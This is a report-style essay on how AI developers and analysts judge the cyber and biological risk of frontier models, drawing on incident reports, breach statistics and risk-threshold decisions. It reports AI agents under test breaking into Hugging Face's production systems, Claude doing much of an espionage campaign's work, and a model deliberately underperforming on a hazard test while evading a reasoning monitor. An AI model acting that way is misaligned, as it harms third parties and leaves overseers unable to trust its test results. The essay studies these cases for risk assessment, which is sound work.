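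If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. That fraction isn't Claude's success rate, because Anthropic cut the campaign short, may have missed some intrusions, and doesn't say how hard the group tried against each target.

The group relied mostly on freely available security tools and developed few exploits of its own. So the campaign is good evidence that a 2025 model could apply known methods to live targets, but not that it could invent new ones. Anthropic says less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. This case doesn't support that, since Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

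### Criticism of the report

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has entered their systems. The best incident reports tend to include them, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. CyberScoop reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that existing tools already detect the techniques it describes. A consultant quoted by The Stack also found no indication of how Anthropic had identified the attackers. Another researcher called the report "marketing guff" in a BleepingComputer article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. BleepingComputer had asked for technical information but received no answer.

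Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), shared some of the concerns about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

Klein's reply partly answers the complaint that defenders got nothing, but it doesn't let the public check the number of intrusions or the 80–90% estimate. Publishing the indicators wouldn't have settled the estimate either. They can help show that an attacker was present, but an outside investigator would need Claude's logs to work out how much of the work a model did. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques isn't really in dispute, since Anthropic also says the group used standard tools.

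Firmer evidence shows that AI agents have broken into a live third-party system. OpenAI (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) both confirm a July 2026 intrusion in which AI agents under test at OpenAI compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Ordinary misuse

Most known misuse is less dramatic. For Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied data on 793 malicious users it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as high or critical risks.

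Most of the techniques were familiar. Verizon looked each one up in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and counted the known hacking programs that use it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program. Because Anthropic sorted the activity into the catalogue's existing categories, the analysis could identify rare techniques but not entirely new ones.

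The data record what people sought help with, not whether the help worked. Verizon's breach records offer a rough check on whether it did. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a system, yet the share of breaches that begin with phishing has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, but the share would also stay level if AI had made every method more successful by the same amount.

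The breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show what attackers have done with the strongest current models.

### How long known flaws stay open

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the catalogued flaws that scanners found on their systems.

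| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that an organisation had fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws that an organisation had not fixed on any machine | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to fix a flaw on every affected machine | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of catalogued flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Individual copies of flaws still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

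In 2025, organisations had fixed the remaining 58% of flaws on some machines but not others. At these rates, an organisation with 16 catalogued flaws would still have about 12 of them somewhere on its network. These rates are a snapshot, so a flaw found in late December counts as open even if the organisation fixed it in early January. The 28-day figure avoids this problem because it is based on tracking each copy of a flaw over time.

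The 28-day figures come from more than a billion records supplied by the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), an article for the company, gives a much shorter median of nine days from detection to repair. This is probably shorter than Verizon's 43 days because Abbasi counts each vulnerable copy separately, while Verizon waits until an organisation has fixed its last one. The nine-day figure also seems to exclude unfixed copies. The 43-day figure is more useful for judging exposure, because one vulnerable machine may be enough to let an attacker in.

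Organisations fixed more copies in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the figures still got worse because the number that needed fixing rose from 296 million to 527 million. Patching was slower in 2022, when about 45% of copies were still open after 28 days, even though there were far fewer flaws to fix. About 9% of the 2025 copies, or 47 million, look unlikely to be fixed soon. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the counts also appear in Verizon's report.

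These figures may be too favourable for organisations in general, because those that pay for regular scans probably take patching more seriously than those that don't. Some equipment is so old that its manufacturer no longer supports it. Between June and October 2025, Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems whose management pages anyone on the internet could reach.

Delays in patching do more harm when attackers can build exploits quickly. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but gives no data for this. The claim is plausible for some flaws, since Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows patches showed that Mythos Preview could turn several of them into working exploits. The tests do not show how often criminals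 do the same.

### Attacks on old flaws

By February 2026, CISA's catalogue listed 1,526 flaws, and Verizon had data on attack activity against 991 of them in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of the 991 showed activity almost every day. Of those, 80%, or nearly 400 flaws, had been in the public register of flaws since before 2024.

Many of those attempts may have failed. Attackers can scan the whole internet for an old flaw with little effort, so constant attempts don't prove that many systems still have it. A flaw's age alone is also a poor guide to its danger. Verizon found that the chance of renewed attacks on a flaw drops by about half after 30 quiet days and continues to fall. After about a year without activity, attackers are no more likely to target the flaw than one that nobody has ever exploited.

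*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, September 2026) argues that opportunistic attackers don't need unknown flaws because years-old ones keep them "well fed". Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of unknown flaws and little evidence that attackers commonly use AI to create exploits for them. But Verizon reports that unknown flaws are becoming more common. Its review of 2025 also cites an analysis that found attackers had used 29% of catalogued flaws before their public disclosure. Even perfect patching wouldn't have stopped those early attacks. Sanabria may still be right about criminals who want easy money, since they can move on when a victim proves difficult.

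Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 20% a year earlier. Some of these flaws were unknown at the time, so faster patching would not have prevented all of these breaches. A fully patched system can also have other weaknesses. Attackers used stolen or misused login details at some point in 39% of breaches. In a separate set of cloud systems run by suppliers, half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions were still unfixed after almost eight months.

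### What failure against a patched target means

Suppose a model never breaks into a fully patched company but succeeds 60% of the time when a company has an old flaw the model can reach. The model would score 0% in a test on current software and 60% in a test on outdated software with such a flaw. If 20 of 100 companies have such a flaw and the model attacks each of the 100 once, it would break into about 12.

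An attacker willing to rob any company can scan for the 20 vulnerable ones and attack only those. For that attacker, 60% is the relevant figure, and the stale environment is the more realistic test. A spy who needs documents from one particular company can't switch to an easier target, so the model's ability against that company's actual defences matters much more.

The 20% in this example is invented, and the real figure can't be worked out from Verizon's data, because an unpatched program may be on a machine that outsiders can't reach, or the company may have switched off the faulty feature. The model also has to find the flaw. On the university network that Lin and colleagues tested, an agent missed four flaws that it could exploit once it had hints. A failed test against a patched target can therefore understate the risk, but counting every unpatched machine as an easy victim would overstate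 it.

Slow patching also makes memorised exploits more useful to criminals. On a server that has gone unpatched for two years, an exploit works whether the model reproduced it from its training data or worked it out.

### Unreported attacks and unreliable claims

Incident reports rarely include the number of failed attacks. Attackers who use AI to break into five organisations have a success rate of 17% if they tried 30, but 0.2% if they tried 3,000. Anthropic could give an approximate number of targets for the espionage campaign because it saw the activity from the attackers' side. But Anthropic published that case because it was exceptional, so the case can't show how AI-assisted attacks usually turn out.

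Successful attacks go unreported too. Verizon acknowledges that victims keep many breaches secret and never notice many others. Victims who detect a breach may not be able to tell whether the attacker used AI. An AI developer can look for misuse in its own records, but it can't see what people do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers. Case reports can therefore make attacks look more successful than they are and still undercount the ones that succeed.

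A large sample doesn't remove this bias. Verizon's 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, with a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points, but that margin accounts only for chance. Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on public extortion and espionage campaigns for this edition, so some of the rise from 20% to 31% in the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw may come from that change rather than from what attackers did.

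According to Verizon, ransomware groups (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) repost old breaches and invent new ones to improve their reputations. For the median group, the number of known payments was about 9% of the number of victims it publicised. In Verizon's separate data on ransomware cases, 31% of victims paid. Invented victims could explain part of the difference, but so could victims who pay quickly, because the groups sometimes leave them off their public lists.

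Companies that report attacks have interests of their own. Anthropic had to make the embarrassing admission that spies had misused Claude, but in the same report it portrayed Claude as powerful and argued that Claude's abilities are crucial for defence. Security companies can gain customers when threats look worse. The reports may still be true, but they would be much stronger evidence if a victim or an outside investigator with access to the logs confirmed them.

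## How test results become risk ratings

Developers have to decide how to release a model without waiting for reports of real attacks, so several rate each new model against their capability thresholds and apply the safeguards that go with the rating.

Governments contribute to this process but don't control it. AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra appear in the model's system card, for example, but OpenAI chose the rating. Officials also turn test results into public advice, as the NCSC did after Zero Energy.

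### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

A model is rated Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Both conditions concern what the model can do, so a model that could only describe attacks would meet neither, even if it described every known attack perfectly.

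On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported that much of this work was still on hold and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but mainly in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, so the possible Critical rating explains only part of the slowdown.

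On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and released it two days later. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release. In practice, the rating determines which safeguards OpenAI needs, and OpenAI judged that it had them. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

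The evidence came from execution tests and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. None of the cyber tests used a question-and-answer format. OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag tasks it once used to identify High models because they had become too easy.

The published evidence doesn't quite match the wording of the first condition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes two, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence. It doesn't state which condition Astra met, though its plain-language explanation follows the first. The case for the second condition is stronger than it was in September because Astra has since taken over Zero Energy, although nobody was defending that network.

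### Biology, where nobody can run the final test

Directly testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would involve making one, so developers have to rely on question-and-answer tests, harmless laboratory work and expert opinion.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI gave Astra four tests made up of questions about laboratory problems and compared its scores with thresholds based on how well experts do. Because Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct.

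| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two thresholds without the adjustment and three with it, the third being the one for the tacit-knowledge test. Its scores on that test correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. Treating all 16 refusals as correct is generous, but Astra got 86% of the other 44 questions right, so it would probably have passed if it had answered every question, unless the refused ones were much harder.

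As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and says further laboratory studies may change this conclusion. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to doubt it, because novices did not benefit greatly from using models that scored high on similar questions. But that trial used older models.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A CB-2 model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, because its weaknesses still limit its ability to replace scarce experts.

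The tests behind the CB-2 decision are closer to real work than a quiz is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a 16-hour exercise in which people used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

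So the model saved a lot of time without producing a plan that experts thought would work. Anthropic gives the second finding more weight, which makes sense for a threshold about replacing experts. Mowshowitz agrees that the model isn't CB-2, but asks what score would have changed the decision. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether a somewhat better result next time would cross the threshold.

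Anthropic sometimes introduces protective measures before a model reaches the threshold for them. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, it introduced both CB-1 and CB-2 measures for Mythos 5, though it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. The article proposes adding warning levels between the two, based on which of an attacker's main obstacles a model removes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that in November the company released Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

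### Amazon and Google DeepMind

Amazon gave knowledge less weight when it assessed Nova Premier in 2025. The model knew more about security than its predecessor but solved no more capture-the-flag tasks, and Krishna and colleagues judged it safe to release. In biology, an outside firm asked the model 120 questions. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts thought it definitely shouldn't answer. The answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The firm concluded that this ability was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold.

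Amazon and OpenAI treat refusals in opposite ways. OpenAI's biology tests count a refusal as a success for the model, while Amazon's security test counted an attempt as a failure if a content filter stopped it, which made the model look safer. Amazon's method can show how a product behaves while its safeguards hold, but not whether the model needs them, because the score includes the safeguards' effect. OpenAI's method is better for judging whether a model needs safeguards, though it can exaggerate what the model knows.

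Google DeepMind looks at what each test shows about how hard an attack would be to carry out. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into stages and identifies bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, effort or expertise. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 60 hours to build the exploit and five to write a convincing email. A model that writes the email instantly saves 5% of the work, while one that halves the time needed for the exploit saves 30%. A perfect score for writing emails would therefore matter less than a moderate score for building exploits.

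To choose what to test, the team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new practical challenges, allowing just 30 commands per attempt. It solved 12 challenges, but none of the 12 hardest, and the team judged it incapable of carrying out a complete attack. That result is now only of historical interest. The team reported mostly success rates, although the framework calls for measuring how much time and effort a model saves.

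### The case that knowledge tests overstate risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that risk depends on how often attackers would use a model and how much harm they would do with it, as well as on the model's ability. Attackers are more likely to adopt a model if it cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it enables new kinds of attack and whether it lets people carry out attacks who couldn't before.

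Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried this approach on 100 ordinary requests that an attacker might make, such as for help fixing a script. The three models, all from 2024 or earlier, agreed to at least 90% of the requests and answered between a third and just over half of them correctly. They rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without letting a complete beginner carry out an attack.

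Phishing is their main real-world example. Language models can write fluent emails cheaply, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell sharply when a service that gave out free web addresses closed. If losing free addresses reduced phishing that much, writing the emails was probably not the main obstacle.

The argument is convincing about what a score leaves out, but it is weaker evidence that the risk is low. The "moderate" rating is a judgement, because the framework has no method for weighing its factors against each other. Attackers' behaviour in 2023 is also a poor guide to what they will do with agents. RAND's later results with agents bear on two of the factors, because those agents took little money or skill to run.

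The argument also applies to execution tests, because a capture-the-flag score, like a quiz score, leaves out attackers' motives and the likely harm. The evidence that models and people can give good answers and still fail at the work counts specifically against knowledge tests.

### The replies

Knowledge tests can serve as a cheap screen before expensive laboratory trials like the one in Boston. Failing a test rules a model out only if nearly all capable models would pass, as the worked example on ruling out showed, and the screen saves money only if many models fail. Leading models now pass most of these tests, so the screen is useful mainly for smaller models and for those whose developers have deliberately removed knowledge.

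Knowledge could still be an early warning if models learn about attacks before they can carry them out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such a warning works only if the simpler ability reliably comes first and leaves enough time to act. In cybersecurity, GPT-4o had almost mastered a short knowledge test by 2024, and OpenAI designated its first Critical model in September 2026. The warning came about two years early, but it didn't show when the danger would arrive.

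Barnett and Thiergart also argue that a test can show only the minimum a model can do. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of a set of memory errors. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. OpenAI likewise calls its tests a "lower bound" on what Astra can do.

This is a strong reason to distrust a failed execution test, but only a weak reason to rely on a high knowledge score instead, because a model that can do more than it managed in one test may still be unable to do everything it can explain. It is better to repeat the execution test with a better scaffold and a larger budget.

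The more persuasive argument is that safeguards take weeks or months to build, so a developer that waits for proof may have a dangerous model and no protection. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could be High for cybersecurity, and two months later it treated a model as High for the first time. With Astra, 25 days passed between the "cannot rule out" finding and the designation, and OpenAI spent that time strengthening its safeguards.

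Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss L if the released model is dangerous. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, adopting the safeguards early makes sense when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. If the loss is 50 times the cost, any probability above 2% justifies them.

The large possible loss justifies the precaution, but it doesn't make a passing knowledge score better evidence. In the worked example, a pass raised the probability of danger only from 10% to 11%. A developer with a 2% limit should add safeguards at either figure, so the pass doesn't change the decision. A test can affect the decision only if one of its results could move the probability across the limit.

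Precaution can also hinder legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or block some of it, including the work of people defending their own systems. The company acted in August because of strong performance on practical security tests, not a quiz. The argument from time gives knowledge tests more weight in biology, where developers may have little other evidence until a slow and expensive trial is finished.

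The last reply is that execution tests can overstate risk too, because most of them have no defenders. The lack of defenders hardly matters for OpenAI's first condition for Critical, because an attacker can build an exploit on their own computer, where no victim can interfere. It matters a great deal for the second condition, a complete attack, especially since evasion was Astra's weak point in Irregular's isolated tasks.

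### Showing that a model can't do something

Rating a model below a threshold means claiming that it lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can in principle make this claim about misuse, but only if they are better than the attackers at getting the most out of the model. The claim therefore has to specify the attackers. A developer may well get more out of its model than an amateur could, but not necessarily more than a government. If anyone can download the model, the developer also loses the advantage of having a version without safeguards.

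The evaluators then have to rule out other explanations for failure. They need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, a good scaffold, and a budget large enough that increasing it no longer helps much. The transcripts should show that the model failed because it lacked the skill, not because a tool broke. A failure is most convincing when the test is easier than the real task, as it was in the Boston trial.

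Anthropic's CB-2 decision meets only some of these requirements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of an earlier model in the same series, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while people had two to three hours of skilled labour, which the review estimates was two to ten times the resources. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check the decision using unpublished data.

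OpenAI's claim that Astra is not Critical in biology depends on four tests in which models predict the results of laboratory experiments. On three of them, OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse. Astra missed the threshold on all four tests, scoring 0.53 on one where the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for the other three, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The exact distance from each threshold therefore means little, but the misses are still useful evidence.

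A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on part of the WMDP test and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that did so.

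Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 "can develop novel offensive capabilities". Here Anthropic is reporting what the tests found, which is easier to support than a claim that the model can't develop such capabilities.

Even a well-supported claim can soon go out of date. A better scaffold can overturn it without any change to the model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. The threshold can also change, as it did when Anthropic revised its definition for new biological and chemical weapons in its *Risk Report* of August 2026. Most often, the claim is outdated by a newer model. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in seven months. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not carry out a complete attack. By that September, a different company's model was doing most of the tactical work in a real espionage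 campaign. The judgement may still be true of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but as a claim about AI models in general it would have been wrong within six months.
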